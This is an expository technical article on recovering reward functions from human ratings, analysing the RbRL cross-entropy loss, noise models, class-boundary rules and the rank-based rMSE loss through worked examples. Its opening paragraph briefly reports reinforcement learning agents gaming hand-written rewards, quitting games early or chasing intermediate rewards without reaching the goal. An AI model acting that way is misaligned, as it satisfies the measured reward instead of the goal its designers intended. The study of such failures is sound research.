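# Which reward functions can be recovered from human ratings

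## Learning a reward from ratings, and what it means to recover it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a simulated robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. At each step the agent takes an action a in some state s and receives a number, its reward, given by the reward function r(s, a). Engineers usually write this function by hand and often get it wrong. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes agents that quit a game early to avoid negative rewards, and others that pursue intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal.

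Reward learning infers the function from human judgements instead. In the rating-based form, a person watches one piece of behaviour at a time and grades it, for example as "bad", "neutral" or "good", and a program searches for a reward function that fits the grades. The aim is to find the function the person had in mind. Whether this is possible depends equally on how the program measures fit and how the person turns an opinion into a grade.

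### Trajectories, returns and the two steps

The mathematical setting is a Markov decision process without rewards: a set of states, a set of actions and, for each action in each state, the probabilities of the states that may follow. A trajectory is a recorded sequence of states and actions, and a short one of fixed length is a segment. Once there is a reward function, each trajectory τ has a return, the discounted sum of its rewards:

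G(τ) = r(s₁, a₁) + γ r(s₂, a₂) + γ² r(s₃, a₃) + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. With γ = 0.9, three steps with a reward of 1 each have a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71.

Most of the theory assumes that the person's judgements are based on some reward function r*, called the true reward, whose return G* is the true return. This assumption is substantial because it makes the worth of a stretch of behaviour the sum of the worths of its steps. A rating is one of n ordered classes, numbered from 0 (worst) to n−1 (best), and a class boundary is the return at which one class ends and the next begins.

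Learning takes two steps. A program first fits a reward function r̂, usually a neural network, to the rated trajectories. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions, to maximize expected return under r̂. The steps can run once on a fixed set of ratings, or alternate as the agent improves and produces new behaviour to rate. Either way, the agent never has access to r*. Kaufmann and colleagues note that the first step fits r̂ to predict human labels, while the second uses it to train a policy, and that this mismatch can make the policy worse.

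### Signals, scores, comparisons and ratings

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes TAMER, an early system of this kind, in which a trainer watches an agent and sends positive or negative signals about its most recent actions. The agent learns only a model of the trainer's signal and takes the action with the highest predicted value. It does not add up future rewards, because the trainer has already taken the long-term effects into account. Knox and Stone also observed that the model need not match the signal in size. If it ranks the actions available in each state correctly, a greedy agent behaves exactly as it would with the trainer's own values.

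Later work, such as *Score-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by El Asri, Piot and colleagues, used scores for whole trajectories. *Distance Minimization for Reward Learning from Scored Trajectories* (Burchfiel, Tomasi and Parr, 2016) treats an expert's score as the true return plus some error and estimates the reward by linear regression. If the reward is a weighted sum of k features of the state, a unique solution needs at least k linearly independent trajectories. The paper treats a rating of one to five stars as a rounded version of the real score, with an error of at most half the width of a bin. Rounding had a modest effect in a test with 30 random trajectories over a satellite image and a simulated expert. With only five bins, the learned rewards still led to policies that achieved more than 0.8 of the best attainable value on average. But regression on class numbers treats the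 step from "bad" to "neutral" as equal to the step from "neutral" to "good", which the rater may not have intended.

Pairwise comparisons don't require people to give numbers. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people two clips of one to two seconds each and asked which was better. They trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots with feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions. They modelled people's choices with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one clip is a logistic function of the difference between the clips' rewards. Because the model depends only on this difference, they noted that the data don't determine the mean of the learned rewards, and they set it to zero.

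Most of the later literature builds on or disputes the loss used in rating-based reinforcement learning (RbRL). White, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* because a comparison yields only one bit and doesn't measure absolute quality, so a person comparing two poor clips can't report that both are bad. Among its variants, *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) adds a regression objective to the rating classes, and *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) replaces the human raters with neural networks that take in images and text.

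It is not settled whether rating or comparing is easier for people. White and colleagues' participants found rating less demanding and less frustrating, whereas Kaufmann and colleagues hold that comparisons are generally easier to supply, because a person rating a single clip has no reference point and must stay consistent unaided. Another difference matters more for recovering a reward. A person can compare two clips that both deserve a "neutral" rating, but ratings given without error can't rank those two clips, however many the person gives.

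### Losses, minimisers and three separate questions

A loss assigns each candidate reward function a number that measures how badly it fits the ratings. A minimiser is a reward function with the lowest possible loss, and the solution set is the set of all minimisers.

The most common loss is cross-entropy. A candidate reward function, together with a model of the rater, gives a probability to every possible grade, and the loss sums the negative logarithms of the probabilities given to the grades the person chose. A grade to which the model gave probability 0.8 adds −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22. Minimising the total selects the reward function that makes the observed grades most probable. The loss is incomplete until someone specifies how the probabilities depend on the reward, a point that Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) stress for comparisons in *Models of human preference for learning reward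 functions*. Two methods that minimise cross-entropy can return different rewards because they assume different models of the rater.

The claim that a method "recovers the reward" could mean that the true reward minimises the loss, that it is the only minimiser, or that training arrives at it. These claims are not equivalent. A loss that equals zero for every reward function is useless, even though the true reward is among its minimisers. If a loss's only minimiser is the wrong reward, more data just makes the fit converge more reliably to it.

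*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) proposes a loss, rMSE, that compares the grades with the ranks of the predicted returns. The paper proves that the true reward r* always minimises rMSE if each grade follows without error from the true return, the ranking operation is exact and the model can represent r*. Under the same conditions, r* does not in general minimise the RbRL loss. The paper also shows that the minimisers of rMSE are all the reward functions that place every trajectory in a higher class above every trajectory in a lower one. It calls this set "complete and minimal", where "minimal" means that no member contradicts the ratings, although the set is enormous.

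The network architecture, starting weights and optimiser determine which of the reward functions that fit the ratings equally well a training run reaches, and none of these has anything to do with the person. More data of the same kind cannot remove this arbitrariness, so theorists treat it separately from the problem of having too few ratings. Knox and colleagues, for instance, define identifiability as a property of the process that generates the feedback, independent of the learning algorithm.

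### A ladder of recovery

Identifiability concerns what a learner could determine from unlimited data. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2023) describes a data source as a function f of the reward function. If the true reward is R*, the learner observes f(R*), and a sensible learner may settle on any R′ for which f(R′) = f(R*). The data therefore cannot rule out any change to R* that leaves f(R*) the same. A reward function is identifiable up to changes of kind X if unlimited data would determine it except for those changes.

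The useful kinds of change to returns can be ordered by how much they permit. Suppose five trajectories, A to E, have true returns 1, 2, 4, 5 and 9, and the class boundaries are at 3 and 7, so that A and B are "bad", C and D are "neutral" and E is "good". Each row gives one set of learned returns that a given kind of change permits.

| Recovered | A | B | C | D | E | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
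| Exact values | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 9 | Everything |
| Up to an additive constant | 11 | 12 | 14 | 15 | 19 | Differences: E exceeds D by 4 |
| Up to an affine transformation | 12 | 14 | 18 | 20 | 28 | Ratios of differences: the gap from D to E is four times the gap from A to B |
| Order only | 1 | 2 | 3 | 40 | 41 | A < B < C < D < E |
| Order between classes only | 7 | 3 | 20 | 11 | 21 | Bad < neutral < good |

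An affine transformation multiplies by a positive constant and adds a constant (here, twice the true return plus 10). The fourth row is a monotone transformation, which keeps the order but can change the distances arbitrarily. The last row doesn't keep even the order within a class, since B is now below A and D is below C.

How much can be recovered depends on the data. Exact scores from a faithful judge determine returns exactly. Comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model with a known noise level determine returns up to an additive constant, as *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) sets out. If the noise level is unknown, the scale can't be recovered either, because doubling all returns while halving the steepness of the logistic curve leaves every choice probability unchanged. Error-free comparisons give only the order of returns. Error-free ratings give only the order between rating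 classes, not within them, if the program isn't told where the rater's boundaries lie.

A policy maximises expected return, and the expected value of aG + b is a times the expected value of G, plus b. An affine transformation with a > 0 therefore leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so the top three rungs serve equally well for training in the same environment. Recovering only the order of outcomes can leave the best policy undetermined. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a safe action is worth 0, and a risky action leads with equal probability to a loss of 10 or to a win. If the win is worth 11, the risky action has an expected return of 0.5 and is the better choice. If the win is worth 9, its expected return is −0.5 and the safe action is better. The order of the outcomes is win, safe, loss in both cases, so comparisons between outcomes cannot show which action to take, however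 many there are and even if they contain no errors.

If the environment involves no chance, the order of complete trajectories is enough to identify the best one, but the order between classes alone is not. If only A to D in the table were attainable, an agent trained on the last row would choose C, although D is better.

Most purposes therefore don't require unique recovery. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) describes a weaker requirement, that all the reward functions compatible with the data be equivalent for the task. The usual ways to meet either requirement are to collect more feedback or to assume more about the existing feedback, but more feedback may not be available and the added assumptions may be too strong. The ladder also concerns only returns. Different reward functions can give every complete trajectory the same return, so even the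 top rung may not determine the rewards of single steps.

### Two accounts of the rater

A noise-free rating depends only on which interval between class boundaries contains the true return. The proofs of Kharyal and colleagues assume ratings of this kind. C and D then receive a "neutral" every time, so rating C again adds no information.

Noisy ratings are random draws whose probabilities depend on the true return. Suppose the person grades C and D a hundred times each and calls C "good" 5 times and D "good" 12 times. "Neutral" may still be the most common grade for both, but D looks better because it is rated "good" more often. Someone who also knew exactly how the probability of a "good" rises with the return could use those frequencies to estimate the difference between the two returns. Inconsistent ratings can therefore provide more information than consistent ones. Skalse and colleagues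 prove a corresponding result for comparisons, where answers with logistic noise can be used to recover differences in return that error-free answers don't reveal. They warn that many other kinds of noise lack this property.

Some noise carries no information about the reward. In an appendix, Kharyal and colleagues consider grades whose probabilities depend only on the true class. C and D belong to the same class, so in the long run they receive each grade equally often, and the noise doesn't show which is better. Christiano and colleagues allowed for a 10% chance that a person answers completely at random, because people still make mistakes even when one clip is far better. These random answers carry no information about the reward either.

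Research on ratings mixes the two accounts, sometimes within one paper. White and colleagues include a parameter for noise in human labels in their loss, but their simulated raters compare the true return with evenly spaced boundaries and never err. The loss therefore describes a different kind of rater from the one that produced the data, which statisticians call misspecification.

Kharyal and colleagues had eight participants grade clips of simulated robots and found that they often gave different grades to clips with similar returns under the environment's built-in reward. These differences could be noise, or the participants could have been grading quite consistently by a reward of their own that differs from the built-in one. Distinguishing these explanations would require the same person to grade the same clip more than once.

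## The cross-entropy loss for ratings, and when the true reward minimises it

The loss in RbRL differs from other cross-entropy losses in how it converts a candidate reward function into probabilities of the grades. Whether the true reward r* minimises the loss depends on this conversion and on whether it matches how raters actually grade.

### From predicted returns to class probabilities

The program first computes the predicted return Ĝ(τ) of every rated trajectory under the candidate reward and maps these returns onto the interval from 0 to 1:

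G(τ) = (Ĝ(τ) − Ĝmin) / (Ĝmax − Ĝmin)

Ĝmin and Ĝmax are the lowest and highest predicted returns among the rated trajectories, so the worst trajectory always gets 0 and the best gets 1. From here on, G stands for a normalised return. Adding a constant to all predicted returns, or multiplying them by a positive number, does not change G. The loss can therefore at best recover returns up to an affine transformation, which is enough to train a policy in the same environment. The five trajectories A to E, with true returns 1, 2, 4, 5 and 9, have normalised true returns of 0, 0.125, 0.375, 0.5 and 1.

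White and colleagues next set the class boundaries, 0 = B₀ ≤ B₁ ≤ … ≤ Bₙ = 1, where class i lies between Bᵢ and Bᵢ₊₁. They compute the inner boundaries by sorting the predicted returns and counting how many times the person used each grade. If the person gave the lowest grade to ten trajectories, B₁ is halfway between the tenth and eleventh returns in the sorted list, and the other boundaries are set in the same way. Under the true reward, with A and B "bad", C and D "neutral" and E "good", this gives B₁ = 0.25 and B₂ = 0.75. The rule matches the sizes of the classes but ignores which trajectories are in them, so a reward function that ranks every trajectory backwards also gets two "bad", two "neutral" and one "good". White and colleagues chose this rule because people differ in how generously they grade.

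The last step turns a return into a probability for each class:

Q(i) = exp(−k(G − Bᵢ)(G − Bᵢ₊₁)) / Σⱼ exp(−k(G − Bⱼ)(G − Bⱼ₊₁))

The product (G − Bᵢ)(G − Bᵢ₊₁) is negative when G lies inside class i and positive when it lies outside, so the class that contains the return always gets the highest probability. The noise parameter k sets the margin, and a larger k represents a more reliable rater. For trajectory C and k = 10, the formula gives probabilities of 0.27 for "bad", 0.69 for "neutral" and 0.04 for "good". Since C's grade is "neutral", C adds −ln 0.69 ≈ 0.37 to the loss.

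White and colleagues define the normalisation over the whole set of rated trajectories, but *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Rose, White and colleagues, 2025) and *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* apply it to each training batch separately. A trajectory's normalised return then changes from batch to batch, even under the true reward. In a batch that holds only A, B and C, the normalised return of B rises from 0.125 to 0.33 and that of C rises to 1. No trajectory in this batch is rated "good", so the count rule gives that class zero width at 1, and the formula gives C equal probabilities of "neutral" and "good".

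The second of these papers traced unstable training to such batches. Early in training nearly all behaviour is bad, so many batches contain a single grade. The boundaries between grades then stop making sense, and the learned reward tends to predict the most common grade everywhere. The paper's remedy is to sample each batch so that it contains every grade.

### The squared term cancels

The formula for Q looks like a set of bell curves, one for each class, but its structure is simpler. Multiplying out the exponent gives

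(G − Bᵢ)(G − Bᵢ₊₁) = G² − (Bᵢ + Bᵢ₊₁)G + BᵢBᵢ₊₁

The term G² is the same for every class. The factor exp(−kG²) therefore occurs in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, and it cancels, which leaves

Q(i) ∝ exp(k[(Bᵢ + Bᵢ₊₁)G − BᵢBᵢ₊₁])

Dividing the probability of one class by that of the class below it and taking the logarithm gives the log-odds of the two grades:

ln [Q(i+1) / Q(i)] = k(Bᵢ₊₂ − Bᵢ)(G − Bᵢ₊₁)

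This is linear in G and crosses zero at the boundary between the two classes, where both grades are equally probable. For C, the log-odds of "neutral" against "bad" are 10 × 0.75 × 0.125 ≈ 0.94, so the odds are about 2.6 to 1. Statisticians call a model of this form an adjacent-category logit model. With only two grades, it reduces to ordinary logistic regression with log-odds k(G − B₁).

The slope of the line is k times the combined width of the two classes. If n classes divide the interval evenly, the slope is 2k/n, and for a return in the middle of its class, the log-odds of the right grade over a neighbouring one are k/n². With k = 30, the odds are about 1,800 to 1 for two grades, 3.3 to 1 for five and 1.6 to 1 for eight. The same k therefore describes a rater who almost never errs with two grades but often errs with eight. *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* nevertheless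 uses k = 30 for every scale from two grades to six.

In RbRL, the order of the grades affects the cross-entropy loss through Q, because all the class probabilities depend on the single number G. For example, with five equal classes numbered 0 to 4 and k = 30, a trajectory that the person put in class 3 adds 1.5 to the loss if its predicted return is in the middle of class 4, and 5.3 if it is in the middle of class 1. The same paper criticises the loss for ignoring this order, on the ground that a rating of 3 should count as closer to 4 than to 1. That criticism applies to a classifier with a separate, unrelated score for each class, but not to RbRL.

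Rose and colleagues tested a variant with exponent −k(G − mᵢ)², where mᵢ = (Bᵢ + Bᵢ₊₁)/2 is the midpoint of class i. It differs from the original only by a term that depends on the width of the class, because

(G − Bᵢ)(G − Bᵢ₊₁) = (G − mᵢ)² − (Bᵢ₊₁ − Bᵢ)²/4

With equal widths, the extra term also cancels and the two versions are identical. With unequal widths, the variant's most probable grade no longer changes at the boundary. Suppose 80% of the grades are "bad" and the boundary is at 0.8. The midpoints are 0.4 and 0.9, so the most probable grade changes to "good" at 0.65, which is wrong for trajectories with returns between 0.65 and 0.8.

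### Where the loss is lowest for noise-free ratings

Suppose now that the person never errs, and hold the boundaries fixed for the moment. For a trajectory with grade c, the slope of the loss with respect to its normalised return is

2k(Σⱼ Q(j)mⱼ − m_c)

Kharyal and colleagues derive an equivalent expression. The sum is the average class midpoint under the predicted probabilities, and m_c is the midpoint of the grade the person gave. The loss rises with G when the average midpoint is above m_c and falls when it is below. The average midpoint rises with G, so each trajectory's loss is convex and has a single lowest point.

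A trajectory with the lowest grade has its lowest loss at a return of 0. No class has a smaller midpoint than class 0, so the average always exceeds m₀, and reducing the return always reduces the loss. By the same argument, a trajectory with the highest grade has its lowest loss at 1. The average can equal the class's midpoint only for the grades in between, at a return somewhere near that midpoint.

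White and colleagues describe this differently. They write that Q(i) is highest when the return lies in the centre of class i. That is true of the numerator of Q, but the denominator also changes with G. In their illustration, which has five equal classes and k = 30, the probability of the lowest class is 0.76 at its midpoint of 0.1 and rises to 0.92 at a return of 0. At the midpoint the loss still has a slope of 2.9. For the second class, the loss is lowest at 0.298, very close to the midpoint of 0.3. Kharyal and colleagues also refer to midpoints in their main text, but in their proof they write that the loss is lowest at a boundary or at the midpoint. For the lowest and highest classes, it is lowest at the outer boundary.

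The approximation also fails for the inner classes when k is small. With five equal classes and k below about 3.5, the loss for the second class is also lowest at 0, and the loss for the fourth is also lowest at 1. While the boundaries stay fixed, the five grades then push returns towards only three values. Values of k this small are used in practice. Rose and colleagues, who call k a confidence index, tried values from 0.1 to 10 and recommend staying near 1. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* omits k from the formula, which is equivalent to setting it to 1. At k = 1 the model of the rater is strange, because with five equal classes it gives the very worst trajectory only a 26% chance of the lowest grade. With two equal classes, no trajectory can have more than a 62% chance of either grade.

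The program recomputes the boundaries from the predicted returns, so they do not stay fixed. This matters when the grades are unbalanced. Suppose there are ten "bad" trajectories and two "good" ones, with k = 10. If every bad trajectory has a return of 0 and every good one has a return of 1, the boundary is 0.5 and the loss is 0.081. Raising just one bad trajectory's return to 0.11 moves the boundary up to 0.555. The other nine are now further from it, and the loss falls to 0.070. Raising any other bad trajectory instead would have the same effect, so minimising the loss ranks one bad trajectory above the rest for reasons unrelated to the person's judgement.

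The statistical counterpart of this pile-up at the ends is a model with no finite best fit. In *The Geometry of Existence and Uniqueness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, Sablica, Hornik and Rusch (2026) study a broad family of models for categorical data that includes adjacent-category logit models. They prove that no finite best fit exists whenever some change in the parameters makes every observed category at least as probable as before and at least one of them more probable. In RbRL with fixed boundaries, reducing the return of a trajectory with the lowest grade is such a change, so without normalisation its predicted return would fall towards minus infinity. An analyst would notice the resulting enormous coefficients, which Sablica and colleagues list among the symptoms. Min–max normalisation hides the problem by stopping the fall at 0, so the fit appears sound.

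A related result holds for the cumulative link model, another common model of ordered grades, in which the grade depends on where a latent score plus random noise falls among thresholds. *Neural Collapse in Cumulative Link Models for Ordinal Regression* (2025) shows that, with fixed thresholds and a network that can place every example freely, all examples with the same grade collapse to a single point.

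### Proposition 1 and its counterexample

Because of this pull towards fixed points, r* does not in general minimise the RbRL loss, even if the ratings are noise-free and the model can represent r*. Kharyal and colleagues prove this with a counterexample, as part of their Proposition 1. The loss is lowest when the returns in a class equal one of its boundaries or its midpoint. In the counterexample, every trajectory in a class has a true return slightly above the midpoint, by some ε smaller than half the width of the class. The true reward explains all the grades perfectly, but its loss is higher than that of a reward function that gives the same trajectories returns at the point where the loss is lowest.

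The conclusion is right, but the argument treats the boundaries as fixed, whereas in RbRL they depend on the returns. The counterexample cannot occur in the lowest class, because normalisation gives the worst trajectory a return of 0, which cannot lie above the midpoint of a class that starts at 0. It can occur in an inner class. Suppose three trajectories have true returns 0, 0.6 and 1 and receive three different grades. The count rule puts the boundaries at 0.3 and 0.8, so the middle trajectory lies 0.05 above the midpoint of its class. With k = 10, the true returns have a loss of 0.60. Moving the middle trajectory to 0.5, and the boundaries with it, reduces the loss to 0.55. Equal spacing therefore gives a lower loss than the true returns, even though the three grades contain no information about spacing.

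The proof also requires that the reward model can vary returns freely, which being able to represent r* doesn't guarantee. Suppose the model has a single weight w and gives a reward of w for every metre a robot travels, and the person does care about distance. Every positive w gives the same normalised returns as the true reward, and every negative w reverses them. The true reward then minimises the loss because the model can't represent anything better. Neural networks are flexible enough that the true reward seldom minimises the loss for this reason, although they can't set the returns of trajectories that share states and actions independently.

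Suppose four trajectories have normalised true returns of 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 1, and the person grades them "bad", "bad", "good" and "good". The count rule puts the boundary at 0.5, halfway between 0.4 and 0.6. With k = 10, a trajectory on the correct side of the boundary and at distance d from it adds ln(1 + exp(−10d)) to the loss.

| Returns | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
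| True: 0, 0.4, 0.6, 1 | 0.007 | 0.313 | 0.313 | 0.007 | 0.64 |
| Collapsed: 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.027 |

With the same boundary, the collapsed returns have a loss more than twenty times lower, and no other set of returns has a lower loss. The lowest and highest returns are always 1 apart, so with a convex loss the best boundary is halfway between them. The returns of the other two trajectories can then be at most 0.5 from the boundary. A reward function that puts a trajectory on the wrong side of the boundary adds at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69 to the loss for that trajectory alone.

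The collapse can happen even when trajectories share steps. Suppose the four trajectories show a cleaning robot doing nothing, only sweeping, only mopping, and doing both, and the true reward is 0.4 for sweeping and 0.6 for mopping. The true returns are then 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 1, as before. A reward of 0 for sweeping and 1 for mopping produces the returns 0, 0, 1 and 1, so it has the lowest loss. Training a robot on this reward would not encourage it to sweep. Both this reward and the true one are consistent with the grades. A loss that only penalised contradictions with the grades would not distinguish between them, but RbRL's loss favours the incorrect reward.

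The size of the difference depends on k. At k = 1, the true returns have a loss of 2.24 and the collapsed ones 1.90. At k = 30, the losses are 0.097 and about one millionth, and at k = 100 the true returns also have a loss below 0.0001. As k grows, the loss approaches zero for every reward function that ranks both good trajectories above both bad ones. The collapsed returns remain the strict minimum at every finite k, but when k is large, a training run may well stop long before it reaches them.

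### When the grades come from the model itself

Q is based on the assumption that a rater's grades are random draws with exactly these probabilities. For such a rater, the true reward minimises the loss averaged over the draws, provided the program uses the rater's own k and boundaries.

Let pᵢ be the true probability of grade i for some trajectory and qᵢ the probability under a candidate reward. If the person graded this trajectory again and again, its average contribution to the loss would approach −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ. Gibbs' inequality states that this quantity is lowest when q = p. The proof needs only the fact that ln x ≤ x − 1 for every positive x, with equality only at x = 1. Putting x = qᵢ/pᵢ gives

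Σ pᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) ≤ Σ pᵢ(qᵢ/pᵢ − 1) = Σ qᵢ − Σ pᵢ = 1 − 1 = 0

Rearranging gives −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ ≥ −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, with equality only when qᵢ = pᵢ for every grade. The same holds for each trajectory, so a reward function that reproduces all the true probabilities, as r* does, has the lowest possible expected loss.

Each log-odds line has a positive slope as long as the classes have some width, so two different returns can't have the same class probabilities. Every minimiser must therefore give each rated trajectory its true normalised return. This makes the returns of the rated trajectories identifiable up to an affine transformation, two rungs higher on the ladder than with noise-free ratings, which would identify only the order between classes. Other noise models, such as the ordered-logit and Gaussian ones, can also carry information about distances.

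If the rater draws grades for the four trajectories from Q, with k = 10 and the boundary at 0.5 as before, the chance of a "bad" is 99.3% for the first trajectory, 73.1% for the second, 26.9% for the third and 0.7% for the fourth. The expected loss is now about 1.24 for the true returns and 2.78 for the collapsed returns. Under the collapsed reward, the second trajectory should get a "good" only 0.7% of the time, but it gets one 27% of the time, and each of these adds 5.0 to the loss. Changing only the rater has reversed which of the two reward functions has the lower loss.

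This property comes from the logarithm, and other losses may lack it. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* replaces cross-entropy with the mean absolute error, because the networks that grade in place of people sometimes hallucinate and this error is provably more robust to wrong labels. For a trajectory with grade c, the error equals 2(1 − Q(c)), which is lowest on average when the model puts as much probability as it can on the most common grade. With grades drawn from Q as before, the four trajectories have an expected error of 1.63 under the true returns and 1.14 under the collapsed ones. The change makes sense if the only aim is to find the right class for each trajectory and wrong labels are just mistakes. But if how often a trajectory receives each grade reflects how good it is, minimising the absolute error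 discards that information.

### The noise parameter and the boundary rule

The argument from Gibbs' inequality applies only if the model can reproduce the true probabilities. RbRL fixes k and the method for setting the boundaries in advance, and either choice can prevent this.

The value of k matters because min–max normalisation fixes the scale of returns, giving the worst trajectory a return of 0 and the best a return of 1. With these endpoints fixed, k determines how reliably the rater tells the best trajectory from the worst, and a wrong value distorts the returns in between. Without a fixed scale, a program with the wrong noise level could learn returns on a different scale, as with the Bradley–Terry model, which is harmless for training a policy.

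Suppose the rater grades the four trajectories with k = 10, and the program assumes another value but has the correct boundary of 0.5.

| k assumed by the program | Expected loss of the true returns | Best-fitting returns | Their expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.30 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 2.17 |
| 10 | 1.24 | 0, 0.4, 0.6, 1 | 1.24 |
| 30 | 1.91 | 0, 0.47, 0.53, 1 | 1.37 |

Setting k = 1 amounts to assuming a rater who can hardly tell good from bad. The actual grades are much more consistent, and the program can fit them only by pushing the returns as far apart as the interval allows. The fit collapses in the same way as for a rater who never errs, even though these grades contain the information needed to avoid it. Setting k = 30 implies fewer mistakes than the grades contain. The program fits the extra mistakes by moving the returns of the two middle trajectories towards the boundary, where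 mistakes are common, and this shrinks the gap between them to a third of its true size. The returns of the outer trajectories would also have to move towards the boundary to match their grades, but normalisation keeps them at 0 and 1.

Researchers set k by hand, and the values in the literature differ by a factor of thirty or more. Rose and colleagues chose theirs by how well the trained agents performed. They advise a value near 1, even though their simulated raters never made a mistake and an accurate model of them would have needed k to be as large as possible. Evidently, a k can give good policies without describing the rater accurately. Researchers could instead estimate k from the ratings along with the reward. This can work when the ratings are noisy and the boundaries are known, because normalisation fixes the scale and only one value of k then fits the rating frequencies. With noise-free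 ratings, the estimate would grow without limit.

The boundary rule causes a different problem. If the person never errs, the rule is sound, because under the true reward every boundary separates the trajectories correctly. With noise, the number of "bad" grades need not equal the number of trajectories below the true boundary. For example, if a large set of trajectories has true returns spread evenly between 0 and 1, the true boundary is at 0.8 and the rater has k = 5, then 80% of the trajectories lie below the boundary but only 74% of the grades are "bad". Because far more trajectories lie below the boundary than above it, more are graded "good" by mistake than "bad" by mistake. The program therefore puts its boundary at 0.74.

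No reward function can compensate for this. Shifting all predicted returns downwards doesn't help, because the boundary moves with them. Whatever the returns are, the program assigns a 50% chance of a "good" to the trajectory that is better than 74% of the others, when that trajectory actually receives a "good" only 43% of the time. To match the true probabilities exactly, a reward function would have to keep the trajectories in their true order, but in that order the boundary is always in the wrong place. The loss therefore can't reach the lower bound in Gibbs' inequality, and r* isn't guaranteed to come closest to it.

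Even where the errors balance out, the count rule is sensitive to chance variation in the number of "bad" grades. Suppose the person grades each of the four trajectories 100 times. By symmetry, about half of the 400 grades should be "bad", and exactly 200 would put the boundary at 0.5. With 201, the boundary is 0.6, because the 201st and 202nd sorted returns are both 0.6, and with 199 it is 0.4. More grades make this worse because an exact tie becomes less likely. The expected losses above therefore apply to a program that knows the boundary or learns it as a parameter, not to RbRL with its count rule.

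RbRL thus combines a model of a noisy rater with a boundary rule that suits a noise-free one. The failure in Proposition 1 comes from misspecification, not from cross-entropy itself, since the grades there contain no noise. For a rater who never errs, the matching model gives probability 1 to the class that contains the return and 0 to all others. Under that model, with the boundaries from the count rule, the cross-entropy is zero for every reward function that keeps the classes in order, including r*, and infinite for every other, so it has the same minimisers as rMSE. However, gradient descent could not train a network on this loss, because the loss is flat wherever it is finite.

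## Losses that use only the order of the ratings

When a rater never errs, the cross-entropy loss fails because it pulls the returns in each class towards a fixed point. A loss can avoid this by using only the order of the grades, in which "good" is above "neutral" and "neutral" is above "bad" by unspecified amounts. The ranking mean squared error (rMSE) loss of Kharyal and colleagues uses only this order and needs neither class boundaries nor a noise parameter. It is the core of their method, Ranked Return Regression for RL (R4).

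### From grades to ranks

The program groups the rated trajectories by grade and draws one at random from each of the n classes. The reward model predicts the returns of these n trajectories, and the program ranks them from 0 (lowest) to n−1 (highest). The loss is the mean squared difference between each trajectory's predicted rank R̂ and its class number c:

L = (1/n) Σ (R̂(τ) − c(τ))²

Each draw contains one trajectory per class, so the class numbers, like the ranks, run from 0 to n−1, and the two can match exactly. Kharyal and colleagues give an example with three trajectories in classes 1, 2 and 0. If their predicted ranks are 0, 2 and 1, the loss is [(0 − 1)² + (2 − 2)² + (1 − 0)²]/3 = 2/3, because the model has ranked the "bad" trajectory above the "neutral" one. Each training update averages the loss over 64 draws to make learning more stable.

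Multiplying out the squares shows what the loss measures. With exact ranks and no ties,

L = (2/n) × (the sum of k − j over all pairs in the wrong order)

where j < k are the class numbers of the two trajectories in a pair. The ranks and the class numbers are the same n numbers, so their squares have the same sum, and the loss equals (2/n)(Σk² − ΣkR̂ₖ), where R̂ₖ is the rank of the trajectory from class k. That rank is the number of trajectories below it. A pair therefore adds k to ΣkR̂ₖ if its order is right and only j if it is wrong. In the example, one pair is in the wrong order and its classes are one apart, which gives 2/3 × 1.

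The class numbers still matter when the model makes mistakes, since confusing "good" with "bad" adds twice as much to the loss as confusing "good" with "neutral", but they don't affect which reward functions reach a loss of zero.

### Making ranks differentiable

Gradient descent can't use exact ranks. A small change in a return usually leaves every rank unchanged, so the gradient is zero, and when a rank does change, it jumps. R4 instead uses the soft ranks from *Fast Differentiable Sorting and Ranking* (Blondel, Teboul and colleagues, 2020). Each ordering of the numbers 0 to n−1 is a point in n-dimensional space, and the smallest convex shape that contains all these points is called the permutahedron. The soft ranks are the coordinates of the point in the permutahedron nearest to the vector of returns divided by a regularisation strength h.

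For returns of 0, 0.4 and 1, a strength of h = 0.4 gives soft ranks of exactly 0, 1 and 2, while h = 1 gives 0.53, 0.93 and 1.53. Blondel and colleagues prove that soft ranks never reverse the order of the returns, and that they equal the exact ranks if neighbouring returns in the sorted list differ by at least h. If all neighbouring returns differ by less than h, each soft rank is the return divided by h, plus a constant, and rMSE then amounts to regressing the returns on the class numbers. Training pushes the returns apart until the gaps reach h, and then the gradient vanishes.

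### Theorem 1: the solution set

We call a reward function order-consistent if it gives every trajectory in a higher class a higher return than every trajectory in a lower class. Kharyal and colleagues state in Theorem 1 that, if the ratings are noise-free, the ranks are exact and the model can represent r*, a reward function that the model can represent minimises rMSE if and only if it is order-consistent.

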